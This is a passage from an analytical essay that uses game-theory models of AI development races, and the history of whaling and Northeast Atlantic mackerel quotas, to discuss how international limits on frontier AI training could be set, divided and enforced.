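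Suppose, for example, that each of 100 countries can make a cut that costs it 1 and is worth 0.4 to every country, including itself. A country that cuts alone loses 0.6, so none does. If three countries cut together, each gets 1.2, a net gain of 0.2. If one of them left, the other two would get only 0.8 each and would stop cutting, so all three stay. A fourth country has no reason to join, because the three will cut anyway and joining would cost it 1 for an extra 0.4. The treaty therefore stops at three members, although each country would gain 39 if all 100 cut.

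If each cut is instead worth only 0.011 to every country, members recover the cost of their cuts only once 91 have joined, so nearly every country has to sign. Even if all 100 took part, each would gain just 0.1. In this example, participation is broad only when countries gain little from it.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, though that number can be below three or as high as 200, depending on the problem. His *Consensus Treaties* argues that countries often do better with the deepest commitment everyone will accept, even if it is shallow, than by letting a few members do all the work. The early whaling limits, which the Commission set above its scientists' advice, look like a shallow commitment of this kind. They show the danger that a limit everyone accepts can still be too high to protect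 the whales.

Frontier AI looks better in this respect than most environmental problems. The United States and China host nearly all of it, so a deep treaty would need few members at first. That advantage would shrink if cheaper training methods let more countries develop frontier AI.

### When a cheat keeps its lead

Fishers who let a stock recover can catch more fish later, usually within a few seasons. During an AI pause, safety research advances and institutions become better prepared, but no stock grows for the parties to harvest. The main benefit is avoiding a disaster.

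Cheating also has longer-lasting effects in AI than in fishing. A fleet caught overfishing has sold its extra fish and competes next season on much the same terms as before, but a company that secretly trained a forbidden model still has the model and knows how it made it. In the two-fleet game, suppose the cheat earns 2 a season after detection instead of 1, because it kept some of its lead. The right-hand side of the condition rises from one half to two thirds, and d must reach 0.90 at k = 4 and 0.96 at k = 10. If the cheat earns 3 or more a season after detection, no amount of patience is enough, because being caught is no worse than complying. If the lead were decisive, nobody could retaliate.

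The possibility of disaster, by contrast, favors restraint. With d = 0.9 and k = 10, cheating in the original game is worth about 36 over the whole future and restraint is worth 30. Suppose a violation creates a 5% chance, in every period from then on, of a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing, while restraint creates no such risk. The value of cheating then falls to about 29, which is less than the value of restraint.

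The appeal of cheating therefore depends partly on why the contest might end. If it might end regardless of what anyone does, the future counts for less and cheating becomes more attractive. If cheating might end it, the cheater also risks its own future. But a company that is confident in its own safety methods will put that 5% chance near zero, which returns the calculation to 36 against 30.

### Racing with no agreement

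*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work on AI races starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, so caution slows a team down. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of working as intended and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

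The model also has a measure of enmity, e. At 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, each trims its safety until the extra chance of winning is no longer worth the extra risk. With n teams, the chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Here μ measures how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. Setting μ to 1 gives these results, with the last column covering teams that all know each other's capabilities:

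| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk, capabilities unknown | Disaster risk, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Less hostility helps, and in these cases so does having fewer teams. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that numbers also matter among firms dividing scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human cognitive work. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to lose, on average, from reaching AGI.

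The last column is more surprising. When capabilities are public, the leading team can see how close the runner-up is and cuts safety to stay ahead, which seems to count against inspection. But these teams race once and have no agreement to enforce, so the information only shows them how tight the race is. In a repeated game, each side needs to know whether the other has kept its promise. An inspector could in principle report that a company stayed under its limit without revealing how good its models are.

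### How bad, and how likely

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a threshold for how dangerous building AI must be to make pausing attractive to two rivals. Let W be the value of winning safely, D the size of the loss in a disaster, and p the probability that the winner's AI causes one. If neither side builds, nothing changes. Building while the other side pauses is worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative once p exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 50% if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

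Above the threshold, the temptation T is lower than the reward R, so the condition on d^k holds at any detection lag. Neither side wants to cheat on a pause that it trusts the other to keep. Racing by both sides also remains stable, because a side that expects its rival to build anyway would rather try to get there first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other. One commenter objected that leaders may not dread disaster nine times as much as they want to win, since superintelligence might save them from dying of old age. That is a fair point about individuals, but governments may well weigh these outcomes differently from the people who run AI companies.

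*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organization RAND, adds time to the model. Suppose reaching AGI first is worth 10, coming second is worth 4, and a careful country has a 20% chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating against a careful rival then raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, a gain of 0.3 × (10 − 4) = 1.8. If acceleration also does less than 1.8 of harm to each country, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it does more than 1.8, mutual caution is stable.

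If the shared cost is below 1.8, countries may still hold back if careful development brings them more than accelerating does until AGI arrives. With a shared cost of 1, for example, accelerating has an advantage of 0.8. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in a given round, caution needs to yield only about 0.09 more per round than accelerating to offset that advantage, but at a 50% chance it needs to yield 0.8 more. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer for countries that put the shared cost below 1.8, and easier for those that put it higher. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, likewise finds that accumulating existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

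*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a leader from a follower, which neither calculation above does. It assumes, based on surveys of researchers, that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and derives how bad a catastrophe must be, relative to the value of a safe win, before a state prefers to pause. Its formulas give the following figures when the states are fairly sure that superintelligence is achievable. In the lower rows, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both sides behave alike.

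| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equals, winner takes all | above 1.6 | above 8.9 |
| Either of two equals, winner's advantage 30% smaller | above 0.8 | above 5.9 |
| Leader, winner takes all | at any cost | above 1.4 |
| Follower, winner takes all | above 3.6 | above 16.4 |

In this model, two equally matched sides can sustain a pause if they trust each other and believe a catastrophe would be three times as bad as a safe win is good. If they share that belief but one side is ahead, the leader pauses and the follower keeps racing to catch up. The leader has the stronger reason to hold back, contrary to President Trump's argument that a country in front has no reason to do anything. But a pause here means proceeding with maximum safety, and somebody still wins in the end, so it is closer to Amodei's pacing than to a ban.

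Governments' decisions depend on how much harm they believe a disaster would do. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking this harm more seriously, and cite open letters, polls and the safety institutes that several governments set up from 2023 onwards. These are signs of concern, but they are little help in judging whether a president or a party leader would consider disaster worse than defeat.

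### The case that danger doesn't deter

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his model the race is already under way, the winner takes everything, and a disaster hits both sides whoever causes it. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a disaster, and the chance of one is 20% whichever side deploys its AI first. A country that expects its rival to deploy anyway has an expected loss of 200 whether or not it waits, so only the prize affects its decision. A disaster ten times worse would raise the expected loss to 2,000 either way without changing the decision.

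*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that states value being ahead of their rivals more than they value safety. Under that assumption, a state that pauses alone loses security immediately, while the danger it avoids is in the future.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the rival will deploy no matter what. If one country's restraint leads the other to hold back too, the comparison is between losing 200 and losing nothing, and the size of the disaster matters again. Tan draws this contrast with the RAND model, in which countries choose before the race begins. His result counts most against the hope that fear alone will stop a race, and it leaves room for an agreement in which each side's conduct depends on the other's. He also finds that sharing the prize could remove the incentive to rush, which is an example of a payment that changes the payoffs.

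Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race risks both war between great powers and loss of control over the AI. Cooperation is then in each state's interest, and the obstacle is a lack of trust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing weakens the safety research that is supposed to make racing safe. Much of that research consists of tests for dangerous capabilities, and a test loses most of its value if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails.

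### Finding out in time

The model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) again includes the detection lag. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction of full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means developing AI only as fast as safety research advances.

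Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by about 30% and lowers its rival's by 20%. Suppose also that safety advances at half speed, and that the risk of disaster is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. If both firms race, their profits grow about 5 percentage points a year faster than if both slow to the speed of safety, so they race when the risk from racing is below 5% a year. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up about 15 points of growth a year. When the risk is above 15%, slowing down is worth even that loss, so a race in which neither firm ever slows can't last. Between 5% and 15%, it is stable for both firms to race or for both to slow down, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

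In this middle range, the lag before cheating is discovered matters. Suppose firms can see each other's models only on release. A firm that races in secret for six months, while safety and its rival advance at half speed, gains a lead of three months' full-speed development, and it keeps that lead after its rival finds out. Beyond some maximum lag, the lead outweighs the harm to the firm from the race it provokes, and pacing fails. This is the d^k condition in another form, except that the cheat keeps what it gained. Below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough to make pacing work, and above the upper one pacing can survive any lag. One suggestion is to put evaluators inside the companies to shorten the lag, and Anthropic has already let some in.

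Faster detection can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can stop only once, permanently, and that suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. Both race until disaster if trust is low, while moderate trust makes it possible for them either to stop at once or to race forever. But a firm that will quickly learn when its rival stops has a reason to wait for the rival to stop first. Somewhat better monitoring can therefore destroy an agreement to stop early. Much better monitoring restores it, because a firm that stops can count on the other to follow almost immediately.

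## Setting the limit and dividing it

To set a limit they can keep, competitors have to agree on how much they may take in total and how to divide it. Disputes over the shares often wreck the agreement on the total. Lodge, Anderson and colleagues (2007), in *Recommended Best Practices for Regional Fisheries Management Organizations*, call the failure to share out fishing fairly the greatest threat to the stability of an RFMO's rules. They describe how developing countries ask for a place in a fishery that is already full and established fleets refuse to shrink. Members then raise the total to fit both, hoping to cut back together later. In the 2000s, for example, the limits for eastern bluefin tuna were far above the scientific advice.

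Competitors also have to choose what to count. The whaling nations chose badly.

### Blue whale units

Under the Whaling Commission's early rules, the factory-ship fleets in the Antarctic could catch a combined total of 16,000 "blue whale units" a season. One unit equaled one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. The ratios roughly follow how much oil each species yields, so the measure suited companies that sold oil.

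The limit did very little to protect any particular species. Fleets could fill it with 16,000 blue whales, 32,000 fin whales or 96,000 sei whales, and the rules largely left the choice to them. A blue whale used up as much of the limit as two fin whales and gave about as much oil, but the crew only had to chase and kill one animal. Gunners therefore had good reason to shoot blue whales first, however few remained.

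When fleets hunt a single species, they eventually ease off somewhat as it becomes scarce, because searching for it no longer covers their costs. Blue whales were still hunted after they became scarce, because fin whales paid for the voyage and crews killed any blue whale they met along the way. The total catch also hid the damage, since fleets could report a number close to the limit year after year while the most valuable species disappeared.

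The fleets also raced to catch whales before the season closed. Each government had to report its catch within two days of the end of every week, and officials closed the season for everyone once the total approached the limit. If ten equal fleets shared the 16,000 units, each would get 1,600. If one fleet bought two more catcher boats, it might take 1,900 before the season closed, leaving less for the other nine. If all ten bought two more, each would get 1,600 again but have two extra boats to pay for. In the decade after the war, the Antarctic season shrank from about four months to about two as companies added larger and faster catchers.

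By the 1964–65 season, 15 Japanese factory expeditions with 172 catcher boats could find and kill only 20 blue whales, according to HSI, an animal protection charity. The Commission's scientific advisers had already warned that the species might be past recovery, but Japan rejected their report and insisted that some areas stay open. The Commission finally protected blue whales throughout the Antarctic in 1965. Whalers turned to fin, sei and sperm whales, and in the 1970s to minke whales, which earlier crews had seldom hunted. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Whaling* concludes that the quotas barely reduced the number of whales killed below the prewar level.

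In 1972 the Commission dropped the blue whale unit and began to set a separate limit for each species. This solved the counting problem, but it came about a decade too late to help the blue whale.

### Five countries and one quota

National shares would have ended the race, because a fleet with a guaranteed share can hunt at its own pace. But the whaling convention barred the Commission from assigning them, so the five countries with Antarctic factory fleets had to negotiate shares among themselves, and began talks in 1958. The Soviet Union, which was building new factory ships, wanted a fifth of the total. Norway, Japan, Britain and the Netherlands could not agree how to split the rest.

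Norway and the Netherlands left the convention in 1959, and the Commission then suspended the Antarctic limit for two seasons. The five whaling countries signed a deal to divide the limit in 1962, after four years of negotiation. Japan got 33%, Norway 32%, the Soviet Union 20%, Britain 9% and the Netherlands 6%. By then the fleets could no longer find enough whales to reach the limit.

Britain and the Netherlands soon sold their ships and their shares to Japan and stopped Antarctic whaling. The Bureau of International Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics No. LXVI* (1970) gives the limit for the 1969–70 season as 2,700 units, a sixth of the original figure. Japan had 1,493 of those, the Soviet Union 976 and Norway 231.

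None of the five whaling countries disputed that there should be a limit, but they disagreed over what percentage each should get, and for two seasons there was no limit on the catch. A treaty that sets the total and leaves the shares for later, as the whaling convention did, delays the harder negotiation until the fleets have grown and each country has more to lose.

### Mackerel, where the shares add up to more than the whole

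Northeast Atlantic mackerel has the opposite arrangement. The governments whose fleets fish it set national quotas, and all receive the same scientific advice from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea. But they have never agreed on a division of the catch that includes all of them. From 2000 to 2008, the total allowable catch stayed close to the advice. Then the fish began to appear in large numbers farther north and west. Iceland's catch rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 112,286 in 2008, and the Faroe Islands' from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011. The countries with established mackerel fisheries didn't cut their catches to make room.

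The figures below, in thousands of tonnes, come from ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025). Where ICES advised a range, the last column compares the catch with the top of that range.

| Year | Advised maximum | Sum of declared quotas | Catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 527–572 | 885 | 877 | 53% |
| 2011 | 529–672 | 959 | 950 | 41% |
| 2012 | 586–639 | 927 | 900 | 41% |
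| 2013 | 497–542 | 906 | 937 | 73% |
| 2014 | 927–1,011 | 1,392 | 1,402 | 39% |
| 2015 | 831–906 | 1,229 | 1,216 | 34% |
| 2016 | 774 | 1,057 | 1,100 | 42% |
| 2017 | 857 | 1,173 | 1,161 | 35% |
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 | 86% |
| 2019 | 770 | 864 | 838 | 9% |
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 1,032 | 12% |
| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 1,083 | 27% |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 | 32% |
| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 1,057 | 35% |
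| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 | 21% |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (expected) | 31% |

The catch never exceeded the combined quotas by more than about 4%, and in most years it fell short of them. The boats, as a group, broadly kept to what their governments allowed. The overfishing came from governments publicly setting quotas too high before the season opened, so better inspection at sea would have changed very little.

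In September 2025 the scientists reported that the spawning stock had fallen below the level needed to reliably produce enough young fish. They advised catching no more than 174,357 tonnes in 2026, a cut of 70%. The European Union asked the other members of the regional fisheries body to follow the advice, but most refused, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction*.

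Four of the six coastal governments, the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom, then made their own deal. It added Iceland to a June 2024 deal between the other three, reported in IceNews' *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK* (2024). In their *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025), the four set a total catch of 299,010 tonnes for 2026, about 71% above the advice, and took 79.45% of it for themselves. The deal runs through 2028. The EU and Greenland stayed outside the deal, as did Russia, which fishes the stock mainly in international waters.

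The four left 61,447 tonnes for all the others. Russia alone set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). Together, the four and Russia had therefore claimed more than the whole total before the EU caught a single fish. (The other members of the regional body have since voted to cap Russia's catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes.)

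In December 2025, the EU adopted the full 70% cut on its own. After failing to persuade the others to cut as deeply, it moved to the same 48% cut as the four on 30 March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU limits reduction in mackerel fishing quotas in 2026 in North-East Atlantic* (2026). European fishing companies had complained that the four-party deal rewarded countries for years of inflated quotas, Fish Focus reported. The companies have a commercial interest in saying so, but the incentive they describe is real. If negotiators base shares partly on recent catches, a government that overfishes during the talks strengthens its claim to a larger share.

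The scientists' own forecasts suggest why each government could justify the larger total to itself. They put the chance that the stock would still be below the critical level in 2027 at 39% with no fishing, 50% if everyone followed the advice, and 57% at the total the four chose. Adding seven percentage points of risk for an extra 125,000 tonnes of fish may seem reasonable in a single year, but governments had accepted some version of this trade every year since 2010.

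The stock did recover a little. *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), from Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, estimates it at 3.2 million tonnes, just above the critical level. It projects a 2026 catch of around 400,000 tonnes, which is more than twice what scientists advised but about half the previous year's catch. The advised catch for 2027 has doubled to 352,938 tonnes. A year earlier, the scientists had forecast a 2026 stock of under 2.8 million tonnes even if nobody fished, so most of the improvement must come from more young fish than they expected or from a revised estimate. It is therefore little evidence that the decision on the 2026 total was right, although a Scottish industry leader says in Strong's *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (2026) that it vindicates the decision. In October 2026 the governments still had no deal that covered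 all of them.

### Boats that catch more every year

Some managers limit fishing effort, meaning the number of boats or the days they may spend at sea, because boats are easier to count than fish. But as skippers buy better sonar, satellite navigation and stronger nets, the same number of boats can catch more fish in the same number of days. A quota in tonnes doesn't have this problem, because it limits the catch directly.

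Maria Palomares and Daniel Pauly collected more than fifty estimates of this effort creep in *On the creeping increase of vessels' fishing power* (2019). They found that fishing power grows by about 2% a year over the long run. At that rate, 100 boats can catch as much after ten years as 122 could at the start (1.02^10 = 1.22). To hold the fleet's catching power steady, managers would have to retire 18 of the 100 boats over the decade. At 4% a year, the gain would be 48% and they would have to retire 32.

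A 2% annual gain in fishing power is easy to ignore in any one year, and a manager who proposes scrapping two boats in a hundred to offset better sonar will be unpopular. But after 35 years of such gains, the fleet's fishing power doubles even if no boats are added.

### How fast better methods erode a compute cap

A cap on training compute is an effort limit, and creep is far faster in AI than in fishing. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a fall of nearly two-thirds a year. At that rate, AI methods improve as much in ten weeks as fishing gear does in ten years.

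The ten-thousand-chip run described earlier is thirty times the Scher draft's main ceiling of 10^24 operations, a gap that about 4.9 halvings of the compute needed would close. If the trend continued, a developer who stayed under the ceiling could match that forbidden run in a little over three years. Under Ho and colleagues' uncertainty range, a halving every 5 to 14 months, it would take from two to nearly six years.

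To hold capability steady, the parties would have to cut the ceiling to about 3.5 × 10^23 operations after one year and 1.3 × 10^23 after two. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that better training data would also let models improve under a compute cap. A schedule of cuts written into the treaty would spare the parties from arguing over the ceiling every year, much as a harvest strategy does for a fish stock, though somebody would still have to measure the creep.

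A cap might also slow the creep, because some improvements help only in very large runs and researchers need compute to test their ideas. But AI systems now do a growing share of the research, and the estimate by Ho and colleagues predates this change.

The newest evidence comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures for 13 models, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Two days later METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, analyzed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

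Developers can lower loss by using more compute or by finding better methods, so falling loss does not measure algorithmic progress alone. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate the two without knowing how much compute each model took. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a commenter who thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration. If so, a cap on operations would now erode much faster than the eight-month halving implies.

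The forum writer gw offers a duller explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. The sharp bend would then reflect delayed progress, and the pace should settle down. Two broad indexes of capability show no such bend, which gives some support to a calmer view, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). It also reports METR's tentative suggestion that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

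Even gw's explanation should worry someone designing a cap, because it means that ideas can pile up while a developer isn't training larger models, then take effect together when it starts again. A two-year cap on compute that ended suddenly could produce the same kind of jump.

### Choosing something better to count

Pachocki proposes limiting the result instead of the input. He wants developers to compare their models by loss and to use loss in shared safety standards. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a given milestone.

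A limit on loss is closer to a catch quota than to a cap on boats. It deals with effort creep, because a developer that found a method ten times as efficient would reach the limit with a tenth of the operations and would have to stop there.

Using loss brings back the problem with blue whale units, though, because one number again stands for several things. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for solving problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference.

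Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply and said that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Lorica picks out two of the problems Anthropic raised: companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train. Developers who reached a limit on pretraining would presumably switch to other methods, as whalers switched to fin whales when blue whales ran short.

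Developers might also spend more compute on running a model, letting it work longer on each problem. A limit on training would not restrict this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration on three of four metrics, at about the time developers expanded both reinforcement learning and the compute they used to run models.

The Commission eventually responded by setting a separate limit for each species. The Scher draft similarly gives post-training its own, lower ceiling. An agreement could add a limit on loss to the two ceilings, so that a developer who evaded one limit would probably be constrained by another. Each extra limit is one more thing to measure and argue about, and the measurements are difficult. Pachocki's test set is OpenAI's private code, so rivals would need a common set of texts that no company had trained on.

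Mackerel negotiators also have the advantage of all starting from the scientists' number, even though they can ignore it. No body with the standing of ICES tells governments how large a training run is safe, and the experts who might staff one disagree about whether the danger is close. The figure of 10^24 operations is the judgment of those who proposed it. Without an accepted starting number, each side will tend to propose the total that suits its position in the AI race.

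### Equal caps, or caps that keep the leader ahead

The simplest AI limit is a ban on training any model above a given size. The rule is the same for every country and company, so negotiators avoid the quarrel over shares that broke up the whaling talks. But a ceiling on each training run doesn't limit the number of runs, just as a maximum length for fishing boats doesn't limit the number of boats. A country with five times as many chips can still run five times as many experiments below the ceiling.

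The level of the ceiling also determines which country gives up more. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the ceiling is above anything China has trained but below the largest American runs, the United States has to stop while China may continue until it reaches the ceiling, and most of the American lead could be gone within a year. If the ceiling is below the largest runs of both countries, neither can train a larger model. Both keep the models they have, so the American lead lasts until one side finds better methods.

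Governments could instead cap each country's total training compute, but they would then have to decide how large each country's share would be. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. These early 2025 figures will have changed, but we can use them for an illustration in which the world has 100 units of compute.

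| Rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 75 | 15 |
| Each cuts by half | 37.5 (down 50%) | 7.5 (down 50%) |
| Same combined total, split equally | 22.5 (down 70%) | 22.5 (up 50%) |
| Both held to China's present level | 15 (down 80%) | 15 (no change) |

If both countries cut by the same percentage, the United States keeps its five-to-one lead. It gives up half its training compute and, in exchange, China's stops growing. China gets protection from an American breakthrough and from any accident a faster race might cause, but it accepts second place for as long as the agreement lasts. Japan accepted similar terms in 1922, when it agreed to keep three tons of battleships for every five of Britain's or America's. It came to resent the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

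An equal split reverses the concessions. The United States would dismantle or idle most of its training compute. China would be allowed as much compute as the United States, but could use its full allowance only if it could get enough chips. As long as American export controls stayed in place, Washington could grant an equal cap and rely on the chip shortage to keep China below it. Chinese negotiators would notice this and would probably ask for access to chips as well as an equal cap.

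A third possibility is a shared speed limit, such as the waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the United States. If both countries had to wait equally long after each advance, a seven-month lead would stay about the same. That favors the leader much as proportional cuts do, but less visibly, since neither country has to agree in writing to come second. The follower may still gain ground, because copying a method is usually quicker than discovering it.

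The follower would probably need the better terms, because in the model by Roussel and colleagues the follower is harder to persuade to pause. A leader that believes in the danger gains more from an agreement, so it can offer the follower a larger share and still benefit.

Whatever the formula, the parties would have to pick a date on which to count each country's compute. If they base shares on the compute each country has when it signs, both have a reason to build data centers as fast as they can during the talks, just as the mackerel states raised their quotas. A past date removes that incentive but penalizes whichever country has added compute fastest since then. That country can refuse to sign, as Iceland would have done if the others had offered it a share based on its 2005 catch.

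Shares are easier to settle when the parties can trade something besides the shares. The four mackerel governments first gave Britain 25.36% of the total. Transfers between pairs of countries then raised Britain's share to 30.55%, with Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands each giving up between one and two points. The transfers were part of a set of bilateral deals signed on the same day. The United States and China also have plenty to trade. China might accept a smaller cap if the United States sold it more chips for running models. Those chips would be worth a good deal to Chinese companies and would add less to China's ability to train a forbidden model, provided that inspectors could tell how the chips were being used.

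## The right to opt out or leave

A government that dislikes a limit, or its share of one, can still comply, but many treaties also let it object and remain a member, and most let it leave. Objecting and leaving are both lawful and public, so the other parties can learn without inspectors that a competitor has stopped observing the limit. They then have to decide whether to keep observing it themselves.

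### Ninety days to object

Article V of the whaling convention, which ECOLEX lists, sets out the objection procedure:

1. The Commission adopts a change to the Schedule and notifies every member government.
2. If no government objects within 90 days, the change binds them all.
3. If any government objects in that time, the change binds nobody for another 90 days, and other governments may object too. If an objection arrives during this second period, the others have at least 30 days from its receipt to respond.
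4. The change then binds every government that has not objected. An objector stays free of it until it withdraws its objection.

A change takes effect quickly when nobody objects. In 1965 the Commission's secretary notified members of several changes on 7 July, and those that drew no objection became binding on everyone on 6 October, according to a letter in the Marine Mammal Commission's treaty compendium. But if one government objects just before the first 90 days end, and another just before the second 90 days end, the deadline for objecting falls about seven months after the notification. A review by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, calls this "leap-frogging" and finds it in several fisheries bodies.

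The second period gives governments time to respond to a rival's late objection. Suppose Japan objected to a whaling limit on the 89th day and the window closed on the 90th. Without more time to object, Norway's whalers would have to stop while Japan's carried on. Schatz (2024) explains in the legal study *Provisions for nullification of conservation and management measures in RFMO objection procedures* that the extra time lets competitors protect themselves from this disadvantage. It also allows a chain reaction, in which even governments that voted for a rule object because a rival has. In the two-fleet game, each fleet held back only as long as the other did. The second period lets governments use that strategy before any hunting begins.

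Governments can object to all or part of a rule without giving a reason. When the International Whaling Commission created the Southern Ocean sanctuary in 1994, Japan objected only to its coverage of Antarctic minke whales, according to the Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018). But a government that misses the deadline cannot object later, and one that withdraws an objection cannot file it again.

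### Five governments and one moratorium

According to *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*, a treaty-database entry, four governments objected to the 1982 moratorium by the deadline, and the decision came into force for everyone else on 3 February 1983. Iceland did not object. Iceland and the four objectors have each taken a different course since then.

| Government | In 1982 | Later steps | Position in 2026 |
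|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | Objected | Withdrew its objection in July 1983 | The moratorium applies |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | Objected | Never withdrew | Exempt, but does not whale commercially |
| Norway | Objected | Never withdrew; stopped commercial whaling, then resumed in 1993 | Exempt, and whales commercially |
| Japan | Objected | Withdrew in stages in 1987–88; left in 2019 | Outside the Commission, and whales in its own waters |
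| Iceland | Did not object | Left in 1992; returned in 2002 with a reservation | Whales under a disputed exemption |

Norway's whalers killed about 2,000 minke whales a year in the decade before the vote, and 752 under the objection in 1986 and 1987. These figures come from the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a briefing by five groups that campaign against whaling. After the 1987 hunt, the government ended commercial whaling because the United States was threatening sanctions, but it left the objection in place, so it needed nobody's permission to resume in 1993. Norway sets its own quotas with the Commission's formula, but uses a less cautious setting than the one the Commission approved.

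Japan killed 5,519 whales under its objection to the moratorium on commercial whaling, then withdrew the objection under American pressure over access to fishing grounds. The withdrawal took effect for factory-ship whaling in May 1987, for coastal minke and Bryde's whaling that October, and for coastal sperm whaling in April 1988. From then on, Japan could resume commercial whaling only if three-quarters of the International Whaling Commission agreed or if it left the Commission. In the meantime, it hunted under scientific permits.

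Shortly before the moratorium, Iceland had objected to a ban on a type of harpoon, but in 1982 it let the 90-day deadline for objecting to the moratorium pass. It left the Commission on 30 June 1992 and rejoined ten years later, after two failed attempts, with a reservation against the moratorium (a condition a state attaches to its own membership). Many members said that this broke international law. If a government can leave and rejoin with an exemption it did not claim in time, the deadline does little to constrain it.

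Chile had earlier ratified the convention with a reservation protecting its rights within 200 miles of its coast, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties. Iceland, however, used its reservation to undo a vote it had already accepted. The practical argument for readmitting Iceland was that no Commission rule would bind it if it stayed outside. Since 2006, Iceland's whalers have killed 1,117 fin whales under the reservation, including 93 in the 2026 season.

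### Japan's departure

The moratorium was supposed to be open to revision. Its text required the Commission to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 and to consider setting new catch limits. The scientists produced a formula for safe limits, which the Commission endorsed in 1994, but nothing obliged anyone to use it. Members who opposed all commercial whaling could keep voting for catch limits of zero, whatever the formula allowed. Japan's last attempt to change this failed at the Commission's 2018 meeting.

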